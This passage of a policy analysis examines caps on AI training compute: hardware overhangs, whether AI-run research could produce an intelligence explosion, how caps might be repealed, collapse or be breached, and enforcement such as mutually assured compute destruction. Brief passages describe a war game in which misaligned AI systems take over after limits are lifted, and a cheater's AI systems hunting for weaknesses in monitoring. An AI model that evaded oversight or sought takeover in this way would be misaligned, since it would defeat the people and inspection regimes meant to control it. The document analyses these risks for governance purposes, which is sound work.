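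### How closely the cases resemble a cap

A legal cap would be most likely to produce a jump if the input had piled up, the rule ended suddenly and developers already knew how to use the surplus. No past case meets all three conditions.

| Case | Was the input stockpiled? | Did a restriction end suddenly? | Did users know how to use the surplus? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Partly: jet engines existed, but few people could buy one | No | Not at first | Two years of very fast progress, then a stall |
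| US warships | No: aircraft improved, but the ships had to be built | No | Largely | Nearly six times the tonnage in five years, during a war |
| Graphics chips before late 2022 | Factories more than chips | There was none | Yes | Years of fast growth in the fleet |
| Pretraining in 2025 | Worldwide yes, at one lab no | There was none | Only in part | A somewhat larger run and a modest gain |
| Five-year cap (example) | Yes, if chip spending holds up | Possibly | In part | Estimated at 1.5 to 3 years of progress |

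There are few past cases, and none is a clean example of a stockpile followed by a sudden repeal, so nobody can calculate how often overhangs lead to jumps. Even if there were three clean examples and none had produced a jump, the true chance of a jump could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate three misses in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

How people found the cases also matters. Heninger searched for graphs with a rapid recovery, which should have made successes easier to find than failures, so it is informative that he found only one. A reader suggested the warships because they seemed to fit. The two AI cases are familiar because they are recent and well documented, and in both, companies were free to train whatever they liked. A company that has wanted to do a larger training run for five years, and has had the chips for it, may behave quite differently from one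 that had better uses for its chips.

The cases show that surplus hardware does not automatically lead to a jump. The fleet already had room for a run 100 times larger than Grok 4, yet the next big run that OpenAI described was probably less than five times larger. The land speed record shows that rapid catch-up can happen. Together, the cases are a modest reason to favour the lower half of the 1.5-to-3-year range. They would be weaker evidence for a cap due to end on a fixed date with the data centres full of chips.

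## Whether the fleet would speed up AI-run research

None of the surpluses in those past cases could do research. A jet engine could make a car faster but could not help design it. A large fleet of AI chips, however, could run many AI systems that look for better ways to build AI, along with their experiments. The methods they found would improve models before anybody trained a larger one.

### How more chips produce better methods

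AI research needs people or machines to think of ideas, write code and interpret results, and it needs compute to test the ideas. Once AI systems do this work, both the work and the tests run on chips, so a fleet ten times larger can supply ten times as much of each. Better methods also make these systems more capable or reduce the compute they need, which helps them find the next method sooner. If each round of improvement takes less time than the one before, forecasters call the result a software intelligence explosion.

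Davidson and Houlden modelled such an explosion for Forethought, a research group, assuming a fixed stock of compute. They estimated that once AI research is fully automated, software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching effective limits. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, they count that as 6 to 16 years of progress. Their model relies on a good deal of guesswork, but it suggests that an explosion could happen on existing chips and that more chips would mainly make it faster.

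A training cap would not limit most of this. At the end of 2025, a leading developer's whole fleet could have done about 11 runs of Grok 4's size in 100 days. By the end of the five-year example, it could do 110 to 540 runs of the maximum permitted size in the same time, or 100 times as many at a hundredth of that size. There would be no shortage of AI researchers either. By Epoch AI's lower estimate, about 40% of the world's supply of AI compute at the end of 2025 could generate 500 million tokens a second, enough to run 10 million agents at once if each wrote 50 tokens a second.

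### Forethought's argument about Plan A

The best-known version of this worry concerns a different policy, "Plan A", which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends. Plan A is a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at almost everything) from 2030 to 2040. The deal holds software back just short of an intelligence explosion, while both countries keep building data centres. The extra compute lets developers get more capable systems from large models whose reasoning people can read, instead of from new and more opaque designs.

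Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from July 2026, compares the growing stock of compute to firewood piled up inside a city while a fire waits at the gates. AI Futures Project has compute growing by about 0.7 OOM a year from 2030 to 2033, which makes it roughly 100 times larger. Another year at that rate and six years at about 0.2 OOM multiply it by nearly 100 again by 2040. Forethought combines this with AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

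speed-up = 5^(growth of compute in OOM)

| If the deal breaks down in | Growth of compute since 2030 | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 2 OOM | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 4 OOM | About 600 times | Less than a day |

Unused algorithms, as well as compute, could speed up an intelligence explosion. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. The number of companies and countries with enough compute for a fast explosion would also rise during the 2030s, and each would have a reason to go first if it suspected another of cheating. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* points out that the plan was written with this problem in mind. The plan's response is a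 threat to destroy a cheater's data centres.

### The fivefold rule under a training cap

In the five-year example, the fleet grows by 2.0 to 2.5 OOM, so the same rule gives a speed-up of 25 to 56 times. If the fleet grows half as fast, the speed-up is 5 to 7.5 times.

Those figures follow correctly from the rule, but they exaggerate the cap's effect because they compare an explosion at the end of the cap with one on its first day. That comparison makes sense for Plan A, where AI is ready to take over research in 2030 and the deal stops it. A training cap doesn't hold back an explosion on its first day, and the fleet would have grown without the cap too. The cap matters because it delays the moment when AI can take over research, and by then there are more chips.

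When the cap ended, developers would be about 1.5 to 3 years behind where they would have been without it. The fleet grows by 0.6 to 1.5 OOM in that time. By the fivefold rule, an explosion that began at the end of the cap would be about 3 to 11 times faster than the one the cap had postponed, so a year's worth of change would take between one and five months. This is still alarming, but far below 56 times.

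Under a cap on raw FLOP, fewer unused methods would accumulate than under Plan A, because developers can use a better algorithm as soon as they find it. The methods left unused would mainly be those that help only in larger runs. Nardo's version of the cap is closer to Plan A. It counts algorithmic progress against the limit, so a developer at the limit would gain nothing by using a more efficient method until the cap ended.

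The drawback of the looser rule is that an explosion could begin while the cap was in force, with every run under the limit. Progress during the five years would then be unusually fast, leaving less to catch up on afterwards. A regulator that looked only at FLOP could miss it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs also set limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls with better methods as well as with larger runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in response and called for avoiding AI self-improvement without human oversight. But loss also misses some improvements, such as what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

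### Where the fivefold figure comes from

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the reasoning behind a rule of this kind. In the model, better methods come from coding work, compute for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. AI systems first automate the coding, then match the best human researcher's taste, and then improve themselves without human help. Along the way, extra coding ability helps less and less because the project runs short of compute for experiments, a shortage that more chips directly relieve.

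Taste can partly make up for a lack of chips, since a researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment. Whether taste alone could drive an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the AI researchers' taste improves compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In some runs of the simulations, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes only months, while in others the explosion stalls until the project gets more compute.

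Five is about 10^0.7, so the rule means that research speed rises with compute to the power of 0.7. An exponent of 1 would mean that ten times more chips always gave ten times more progress, with no duplicated work and no waiting. The forum post on tenfold cuts in compute gives a similar figure, a median slowdown of six times with a range of 3.5 to 8. If that range also holds for increases, a fleet 2.0 to 2.5 OOM larger would speed up research by 12 to about 180 times.

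The similarity is mildly reassuring, but neither figure comes from observing AI systems do research with ten times more chips. AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's parameters rest on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the model, trusts it less to predict how fast an explosion would be than to predict when it would happen. Forethought's example also uses a fairly fast explosion, one that would normally take a year. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland gives a 30% chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance that it does so within three years. A three-year explosion that ran 25 times faster would take about six weeks.

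### Steps that more compute cannot hurry

Some research steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to show a result, take the same time however many chips a lab has. Training also has a minimum length, because each update to a model starts from the previous one. A run that needs a million updates, at one second each, takes about 12 days on any number of chips.

Let s be the share of research time that nobody can hurry, and k the speed-up of everything else. The overall speed-up is then:

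1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

With s at 0.1 and k at 25, the speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.036), or about 7, and more compute could not raise it above 10.

| Speed-up by the fivefold rule | If 1% of the work takes fixed time | If 10% does | If 30% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 times | 20 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 56 times | 36 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| 600 times | 86 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The table probably lowers the rule's estimates a little too much, because an exponent of 0.7 may already include some waiting. The share s isn't constant either. AI researchers with plenty of compute would have a strong reason to replace slow experiments with quick ones, and Lifland expects projects with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. But they would first have to find those substitutes and check that the quick experiments gave the right answers. To fit a year of research into a day, they would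 have to find ways around almost every delay almost immediately. The objection therefore weakens the 600-fold figure much more than the estimate of a 3- to 11-fold speed-up, which a fixed share of one tenth would lower to between 2 and 6.

Extra copies of the same AI system may also add little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) argues that one agent can be as good as one human even though two agents are not as good as two humans. On a loose reading of the evidence in March 2026, agents could make about as much progress on an optimisation problem as a month of professional effort would, but would then stall until they got a stronger model or better supporting software. If that is still roughly true, a hundred times as many agents would reach the same limit sooner but not get past it. They could instead work on a hundred different problems, and AI research has plenty.

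### Slow learners and scarce chips

A more basic doubt is that today's models learn difficult new skills mainly through reinforcement learning, while developers prepare the next version. Between versions, a model can keep notes on its work and reread them, but reading notes is a poor way to become good at chess, and probably at an unfamiliar kind of research. Millions of copies could therefore generate ideas quickly with their existing skills but still wait months for a version that had learned from the results. If an explosion needs six rounds of retraining and each round takes three months, it takes a year and a half.

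Kokotajlo counts learning on the job and learning from little data among the few plausible limits of current AI, but notes that the field has overcome many other supposed limits in ten years. Existing models may already be good enough at technical work to find a way past these two, or at least to automate the preparation of training tasks. A larger fleet would also shorten part of each training round, because chips can generate the model's attempts at a task in parallel. Slow learning is a good reason to doubt a two-week intelligence explosion, but a much weaker reason to doubt that research could go several times faster over a few years.

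The fivefold rule could also understate the effect. Suppose AI systems become able to do all AI research but have too few chips for their experiments to keep progress accelerating. More chips would then cause an explosion that would not otherwise happen, and no speed-up factor describes that change. Forethought thinks dry tinder does the most harm in this case. Making an explosion much faster adds little danger for someone who already expects one and thinks it is 99% likely to cause human extinction. But if someone puts the risk at 10% because they expect scarce compute to prevent an explosion, the extra chips could create a new danger.

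The delay caused by a training cap also matters here. Suppose an explosion needs ten times more compute than the fleet would have when AI first became able to do the research. Without a cap, the fleet would take 2 to 2.5 years to grow that much. Progress in the meantime would be quick but not explosive, and people would have some time to react. If a cap delayed AI's ability to do the research by 2 to 2.5 years, the fleet would already have enough chips by then, and there would be no wait.

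The AIs doing the research might also ease the shortage. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two slower feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which it automates chip production. A cap on training runs would not restrict either loop. According to the paper, software and chip design together could produce an intelligence explosion even if software alone could not.

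### How much AI research AI does now

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on its own use of AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than the human staff until June. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. In October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks...* (2026), which covers OpenAI's November follow-up report.

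| OpenAI's measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

The success rates cover tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. Researchers changed what they delegated over the same months, so better choices of task may explain part of the rise. Performance also varies widely between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. High-level planning was a minimal part of agents' output in OpenAI's September figures, and interviewees in the November report criticised the agents' research judgement.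 The interviewees credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

It is much harder to say how much this activity speeds up progress. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents. If the smaller team with agents matched the full team without them, each person would be about 1.7 times as productive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most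 informative, and the assessment was not a controlled experiment.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Agents were too weak at the time to be the cause. Progress at Anthropic doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because Anthropic got the full benefit of reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

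There is a similar dispute over OpenAI's pretraining loss. Using data from 13 of the company's models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. AI-run research is one possible cause, but the forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, treats a more ordinary explanation as the default. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of human research at once and used the chips that had accumulated. If gw is right, these figures provide little evidence about AI researchers, but they are a real example of developers catching up with a hardware surplus, and a better one than GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores.

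A speed-up of about two times in late 2026 seems plausible, though how much of it comes from AI assistance is unknown. Agents still can't run research by themselves, and an explosion on the first day of the five-year cap looks unlikely. But these figures are moving quickly enough that much could change in five years. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would fall in the second year of a cap that began now. OpenAI also says that compute may become a more important limit on progress as other bottlenecks shrink.

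OpenAI's figures show what one lab did with its chips when a rule restricted their use on its largest models. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop, so total use hardly changed. This is only one week at one company, and a training cap would free few chips at first, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. But the gap between the run the cap permits and the run a lab would have chosen would widen every year, and by the fifth year the cap would leave a large number of chips free for agents and experiments.

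## How the way a cap ends changes the jump

How the cap ends partly determines whether those chips then go into one enormous training run. A government could raise the cap in steps or repeal it overnight. If the cap is part of an international deal, the deal could collapse, or one party could break it while the others comply. The table applies the earlier estimates of convertible share to the end of the five-year example, when the whole fleet could support a run 1,000 to 3,000 times the permitted size.

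| Ending | Who can exceed the old limit | Largest run, relative to the old limit | How soon | How many move at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned rise of 1.0 OOM a year | Every developer, up to the new limit | 10 times after one year, 100 after two | In steps | All of them, at the same pace |
| Sudden repeal | Every developer, on its own chips | 55 to 540 times for a leading developer | 2 to 6 months | Five or more |
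| Collapse of a deal | Companies and governments in several countries | 350 to 1,100 times for a US national programme, 70 to 250 for a Chinese one | 2 to 6 months for companies, up to 2 years for governments | All the large companies, then a few governments |
| Breach | One party | 100 to 320 times with a tenth of the fleet | Whenever it has the chips ready | One, until the others find out |

### Raising the cap in steps

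If the cap rises faster than training runs would have grown without it, the shortfall shrinks a little each year:

years to rejoin the trend = shortfall / (growth of the cap − growth of the trend)

If the shortfall is 2.5 OOM, the trend grows by 0.7 OOM a year and the cap rises by 1.0 OOM a year, closing the shortfall takes 2.5 / 0.3, or about eight years. To close it in one year, the regulator would have to allow 3.2 OOM of growth, which is the normal 0.7 plus the whole 2.5. That is a factor of about 1,600, and in practice hardly different from a repeal.

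The eight-year figure is somewhat artificial, because growth on the old trend would exhaust the supply of chips first. At the example's growth rates, an uncapped run would need every AI chip in the world about two to five years after the fifth year. The date when the cap stops limiting anyone's training runs is more useful.

A cap rising by 1.0 OOM a year would rise 0.5 to 0.6 OOM a year faster than the fleet grows. After three to five years, it would exceed the largest training run a leading developer could do in 100 days on the half of its chips it uses for research and training. After five to seven years, it would exceed what all the world's chips could do. If the fleet grew half as fast throughout, the developer's own chips would become the limit after only one to one and a half years.

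| Growth of the cap | Yearly increase in the permitted run | Time to rejoin the old trend | Time to exceed one developer's research and training chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 OOM a year | 5 times | Never | 6 to 12 years |
| 1.0 OOM a year | 10 times | 8.3 years | 3 to 5 years |
| 1.5 OOM a year | 32 times | 3.1 years | 1.6 to 2.4 years |
| 3.2 OOM a year | 1,600 times | 1 year | 7 to 11 months |

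A tenfold yearly rise in the cap would speed up progress less than it might seem, because software also improves. If better methods raise efficiency between threefold and tenfold a year at every scale, developers would make 14 to 15 months' worth of normal progress each year. If all progress depends on larger runs, they would make 17 months' worth. Closing the whole shortfall in one year would produce 2.5 to 3.1 years' worth of normal progress in that year, or more if methods depend on scale.

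A tenfold increase in compute is still a big step for engineers, about the size of the one that caused OpenAI so much trouble with GPT-4.5. A regulator could instead raise the limit by a factor of 1.8 every quarter, which is also about tenfold over a year. Developers could then test more intermediate sizes, and the regulator could stop raising the limit if one of those models turned out to be dangerous.

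The AI Futures Project would tie the rise to what models can do. After an initial pause, US companies could train again but would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Auditors would measure the best internal models, and the government would adjust the percentages based on the results. A single 100-day run on the remaining 5% of a leading developer's fleet could use 5 to 27 times as much compute as the cap allowed in its fifth year. Switching from a FLOP cap to this rule would therefore cause its own jump of up to 1.4 OOM, after which the largest run would grow with the fleet. The group acknowledges that most of the extra time gained from fixed percentages would come while AI is still fairly weak and time is less valuable.

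The parties to an international deal would have to raise the limit together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that in AI 2040's deal between the United States and China, both countries raise a ceiling on capability at the same time and rate, so neither gains a lead from the change.

### A cap slightly above hardware growth

A regulator could try to avoid the problem from the start by setting the cap to rise slightly faster than the hardware, as ESRogs suggested in 2023. If the cap rose 0.1 OOM a year faster than the fleet, the compute gap in the example would fall from 2.0 to 1.5 OOM over five years, instead of widening to between 3.0 and 3.5. At that pace, the gap would take 20 years to close.

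But with the fleet growing at 0.4 to 0.5 OOM a year, the cap would have to rise by 0.5 to 0.6 OOM a year, close to the trend of 0.7. The overhang would be small mainly because the cap slows growth in training compute so little. After five years, developers would have missed only 0.7 to 1.4 years of growth at the trend rate, compared with 3.6 under the 0.2 OOM cap.

The same margin would also be too small to unwind a strict cap. After five years at 0.2 OOM, the limit would take another 17 to 24 years to reach what a leading developer could train on its research and training chips.

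The suggestion becomes more attractive if hardware growth slows by itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold (about 0.1 OOM) a year by 2031, largely because of a shortage of the lithography machines that chip factories need. A cap rising by 0.2 OOM a year would then grow slightly faster than the hardware, and the gap would start to close without any change in the rule. A regulator could plan for this by tying the cap to the fleet's measured growth instead of fixing a number years ahead.

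### Sudden repeal

After a repeal, every developer could start larger training runs at once. If the five largest US developers still had their 2025 shares of the fleet in the fifth year of the cap, even the smallest could use half its chips for a run 20 to 60 times the old limit. Competition would keep some runs smaller, because developers that all wanted more chips at once could not easily rent them from one another. It would also discourage testing, because a developer that spent a year on intermediate runs would risk losing to one that skipped them.

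The jump also depends on how much notice people get. If a law sets an expiry date, developers can generate data, reserve chips and lay cables between their sites beforehand, which could take months off the wait for the first large run. Regulators and safety researchers get the same warning. If the cap is repealed unexpectedly, nobody has prepared, so developers take longer to start that run, but regulators and safety researchers are less ready for it.

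In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo describes a war game in which the players limited how much compute companies could use for AI development but couldn't see how the companies were using it. Few people could work with the models, so after a couple of years researchers had made little progress on alignment. A new US administration then removed the limits, developers very quickly built superintelligence, and misaligned AI systems took over.

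Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice in the ten or so exercises that began with the United States and China wanting a deal. That is weak evidence of how often real governments would do it, since the organisers set up the game and the players invented the politics. The change of government is realistic enough, though, because any five-year cap in the United States will span at least one presidential election.

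### Collapse of an international deal

A cap could collapse, as some arms control agreements have. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but the last one was suspended in 2023 during the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. An AI deal could fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and Kokotajlo gives a war over Taiwan as an example.

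Governments have more reason to get involved if the cap collapses than if it is repealed. A US national programme could exceed the old trend in training compute, but it would take so long to organise that companies would probably do the first large runs. In a war or something close to it, neither government would want to spend long on intermediate-sized runs, and neither could be sure what the other was training.

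More countries might also be able to join in. In AI 2040, the deal spreads computing power more widely. According to figures that Forethought cites, the United States' share of the world's AI compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everybody else's from 12% to 45%. A simple training cap doesn't redistribute chips like this, but five years of growth in the fleet would still put very large runs within reach of companies and countries that could not have attempted them at the start.

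### Breach by one party

A party that cheats with a tenth of the fleet has 1 OOM less overhang to use than the whole world would. In the fifth year that leaves 2.0 to 2.5 OOM, enough for a run 100 to 320 times the legal limit. The cap rises by only 0.2 OOM a year, so everyone else would need 10 to 12 years to reach that size legally, and they would be very unlikely to wait. Unless they could stop the cheater, they would break or abandon the cap themselves, and the breach would become a collapse of the cap with the cheater already ahead.

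The size of the overhang affects both the reward for cheating and the time it takes. A party with a share s of the fleet that wants a run M times the permitted size, when the compute gap is G, needs:

days of training = 100 × M / (s × 10^G)

A run that is 100 times the limit and uses a tenth of the fleet would take 1,000 days if it started on the first day of the cap, with a gap of 2.0 OOM. If it started in the fifth year, it would take 100 days at the lower rate of fleet growth and 32 at the higher. If the other parties need 30 days to notice the run and another 30 to agree on a response, they would have more than two and a half years left to stop a run that started on the first day. In the fifth year, they would have 40 days left at the lower growth rate, and at the higher rate the run would have finished four weeks before they agreed.

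AI systems doing research would shorten the time further, because an intelligence explosion that started when the cap ended could run several times faster than one the cap had postponed. As under Plan A, a party that suspected another of cheating would also have a reason to go first.

A cheater could also use chips that inspectors never found. The AI Futures Project estimates that a determined search could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Suppose one party hid 1.5% of the world's chips at the start of the five-year example. Those chips could do 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, 1.5 times as much as the largest permitted run.

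If inspectors tracked all new chips, however, the hidden stock would stay the same size while the cap rose tenfold. By the fifth year, even a secret run lasting a year would be only about half the permitted size. If inspectors kept missing 1.5% of new chips too, the hidden stock could support a run 15 to 47 times the permitted size. Keeping records of new chips therefore matters more than finding every old one.

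Kokotajlo makes the related point that anyone who thinks a small hidden stock of chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect the open projects, with vastly more compute, to do it within months. If research depends heavily on compute, a small secret project is slow and the rules are easier to enforce, but if it doesn't, the known data centres are already extremely dangerous, even without a secret project.

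### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI 2040 proposes *mutually assured compute destruction* as its answer to both breach and collapse. Under this arrangement, each side can destroy the other's new data centres. Chips in US data centres need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and chips in Chinese ones need messages from the United States. Each country also builds its new data centres within the other's reach, for example US sites in Mongolia and Chinese sites in Canada. An attack there should be less likely to start a world war than missiles landing outside Washington. Kokotajlo expects that staff about to lose a site would destroy its chips to keep them from the enemy.

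Only data centres built after the deal are at risk of being destroyed, because the aim is to return both sides to roughly where they were before it. In the five-year example, destroying all capacity added since the start would reduce the compute gap from at least 3.0 OOM to 1.0. A 100-day run by a party with a tenth of the remaining chips would then be no bigger than the cap already permits.

Forethought, which broadly supports AI 2040, doubts that the threat would work. One worry is that if detection took several days, a very fast intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheater might have copied its models and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. A cheater with millions of expert-level AI systems could also use them to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.

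The AI Futures Project proposes to address this worry by making research records public. Under *total research transparency*, described in the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, data centres that do AI research would publish records of nearly all their work, while those that only serve customers would keep most of theirs private. Academics, rival companies and foreign governments could read the published records. A cheater can't predict every check that these outsiders will run, though it might learn to fool a small team of auditors. Limits on how much data may leave a research site would also make it slow to copy a large model over the network.

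Publicity works best against slow violations. A breach of a training cap is slower than the explosion Forethought describes, because the cheater has to assemble the chips and then train for weeks or months. A few days' delay in noticing the breach would therefore matter much less. Publicity doesn't reveal chips that a party has kept out of the system, so it still depends on knowing where the chips are.

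Detecting cheating in time doesn't help if the other side responds too slowly. Forethought imagines a cheater that has secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and flies in troops to defend its sites. It suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres abroad. Kokotajlo combines coded messages with exposed locations for a similar reason, since one might work if the other failed. Both he and Forethought expect trouble over who should be able to destroy what, particularly once more than two countries can train frontier models. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centres and China could reach only the others, neither could stop Europe on its own.

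Forethought is most worried that a country would decide not to act when another broke the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation, so neither attacks. Under the deal, the fear of retaliation would protect the country that cheats. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return, so it has a reason to hold back. China would also end up further behind. In AI 2040, it has about half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but after such an exchange, the protected stocks from before the deal would leave it with only a tenth as much.

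Kokotajlo replied that the cost ought to be high. He said nobody should destroy a rival's data centres over a tariff, but a country that expected another to build superintelligence and dominate it would accept enormous losses to prevent that. Lesser violations would lead to ordinary diplomatic pressure. When the interviewer asked whether the economic loss could be so large that nobody acted, he said this worried him. He described a case in which a future US president trusts a company's safety case and goes ahead, while other governments are uneasy but not frightened enough to wreck their economies. He argued that even then, the world would have had several more years to study the risk than without a deal.

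*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan includes very little about how the countries would settle a dispute before it came to destruction. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts may argue for weeks over a dangerous advance in AI. A government might also resort to destruction for unrelated reasons, for instance because its economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's. One of the plan's authors, replying for the AI Futures Project, welcomed proposals for better procedures and maintained that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none.

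Destruction might also delay AI for less time than its supporters hope. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a model of attacks on computing capacity, estimates a delay of roughly one to five years if the country that lost its chips is determined to continue. Pooling the surviving chips in one leading project could recover much of the lost time. Forethought thinks a lasting effect would require destroying chip factories too, and eventually the robots that could rebuild them. After the five-year cap, at least 99% of the fleet would be capacity added since the cap began, so carrying out the threat would mean giving up nearly all the world's AI services even if the factories survived.

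Forethought's possible remedy is to hand the decision from people to highly reliable AI systems as the overhang grows, and have those systems destroy the data centres when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would be catastrophic. The systems would need an almost unambiguous definition of a violation. A FLOP limit on training runs comes closer to this than a ban on dangerous research, provided the parties have agreed which computation counts.

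## Whether to cap hardware as well as training

Stopping companies from building computing capacity is less drastic than threatening to destroy their data centres later. A *hardware cap* limits total computing capacity, installed chips or chip production, regardless of how the chips are used. Governments could combine one with a training cap in several ways, which differ in what inspectors must count and how much overhang they prevent.

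| Rule added to the training cap | What inspectors count | Who could check | Compute gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | FLOP in each large run | Auditors inside AI companies | 3.0 to 3.5 OOM |
| Minimum share of compute for outside customers | How each company divides its chip time | Auditors and whistleblowers inside AI companies | 3.0 to 3.5 OOM |
| No new data centres | Buildings and electricity | Planning authorities, power companies, satellites | 1.6 to 2.4 OOM |
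| Chip production held at the 2025 level | H100e leaving the factories | Inspectors at a small number of factories | 1.7 OOM |
| Installed fleet frozen | H100e in data centres | Inspectors at factories and data centres | 1.0 OOM |
| Half the installed chips removed, the rest frozen | H100e in data centres | Inspectors at factories and data centres | 0.7 OOM |

Every row lets the largest permitted run grow tenfold in five years, so the differences come from how much the fleet grows. In the production row, chip makers keep selling 13 million H100e a year, as in 2025, and the fleet grows about fivefold, from 16 million to roughly 82 million. The limit has to be set in H100e because a limit on the number of chips would let total computing power keep rising as new chips got faster.

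How much a ban on new data centres achieves depends on its exemptions. Even with no exemptions, owners could fill their existing buildings with newer chips that do more work for the same electricity. If efficiency keeps improving by the 34% a year that Pilz and colleagues measured, the fleet still grows more than fourfold, and the gap ends at 1.6 OOM. If the ban lets builders finish sites they have already started, the fleet grows at its recent rate for about two more years, and the gap ends at 2.2 to 2.4 OOM.

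If the chip fleet were frozen, a leading developer that used all its chips for one run in the fifth year would reach only 1.1 to 1.7 times the legal limit, assuming it still had 11% to 17% of the world's chips. A US national programme would reach about 3.5 times the limit. By then the training cap would barely constrain anyone. On the first day, though, the same fleet could support a run 100 times the limit, so a freeze can't replace a training cap in the early years.

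### How much a freeze would slow research

A freeze would also slow research, because companies would have no new chips for experiments. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the training cap alone leaves progress at about 63% of its normal rate, mostly because compute for experiments keeps growing. If that compute stops growing, their equation for algorithms gives:

A after t years = A at the start × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

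Here g is the rate at which algorithms were improving when the freeze began, about 1.5 a year in continuous terms. Over five years, algorithms would become 8.5 times better if β is 1 and about 23 times better if β is 0.5, while the largest permitted training run would grow tenfold. Effective compute would therefore rise by 1.9 or 2.4 OOM. A normal year adds about 1.4 OOM, 0.7 from larger runs and nearly as much from algorithms, so five years under both rules would bring 1.4 or 1.7 years' worth of normal progress, compared with 3.2 under the training cap alone. Labs could reduce the freeze's effect by taking a larger share of the frozen fleet from other users.

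The model leaves out the possibility of a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* finds this plausible once AI can do all the research. If Forethought is right, a freeze gains a good deal of time before that point and much less after it.

### Minimum shares for outside customers

A government could instead leave hardware uncapped and restrict how AI companies divide their computing power among uses. The AI Futures Project suggests minimums of 70% for outside customers and perhaps 25% for published safety research. Companies would keep earning money under these minimums, which would limit experiments as well as training runs.

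A fixed share cuts research compute once and then lets it grow with the fleet. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. A limit of 30% would cut that by 0.2 OOM, which the fleet's growth would make up in about half a year. Adding the safety requirement would leave only 5% for other research, a total cut of 1.0 OOM, which growth would make up in two to two and a half years. The government would therefore have to keep raising the required shares.

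The rule might even encourage companies to buy more chips. Under the 70% requirement, a lab that wants one more chip for research has to install more than three, and under the combined 95% it has to install 20. A lab's decision to do this would depend on whether it could sell the extra output, but either way the rule does not shrink the overhang. If a government used the rule in place of the training cap, a leading developer could do a single training run 30 to 160 times the example's fifth-year limit.

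Enforcement would depend on people with access to the companies. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh enough. It would prefer auditors who can see as much as a privileged employee and can check that outside customers are independent of the company. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, because both would be easy ways to turn permitted inference into research.

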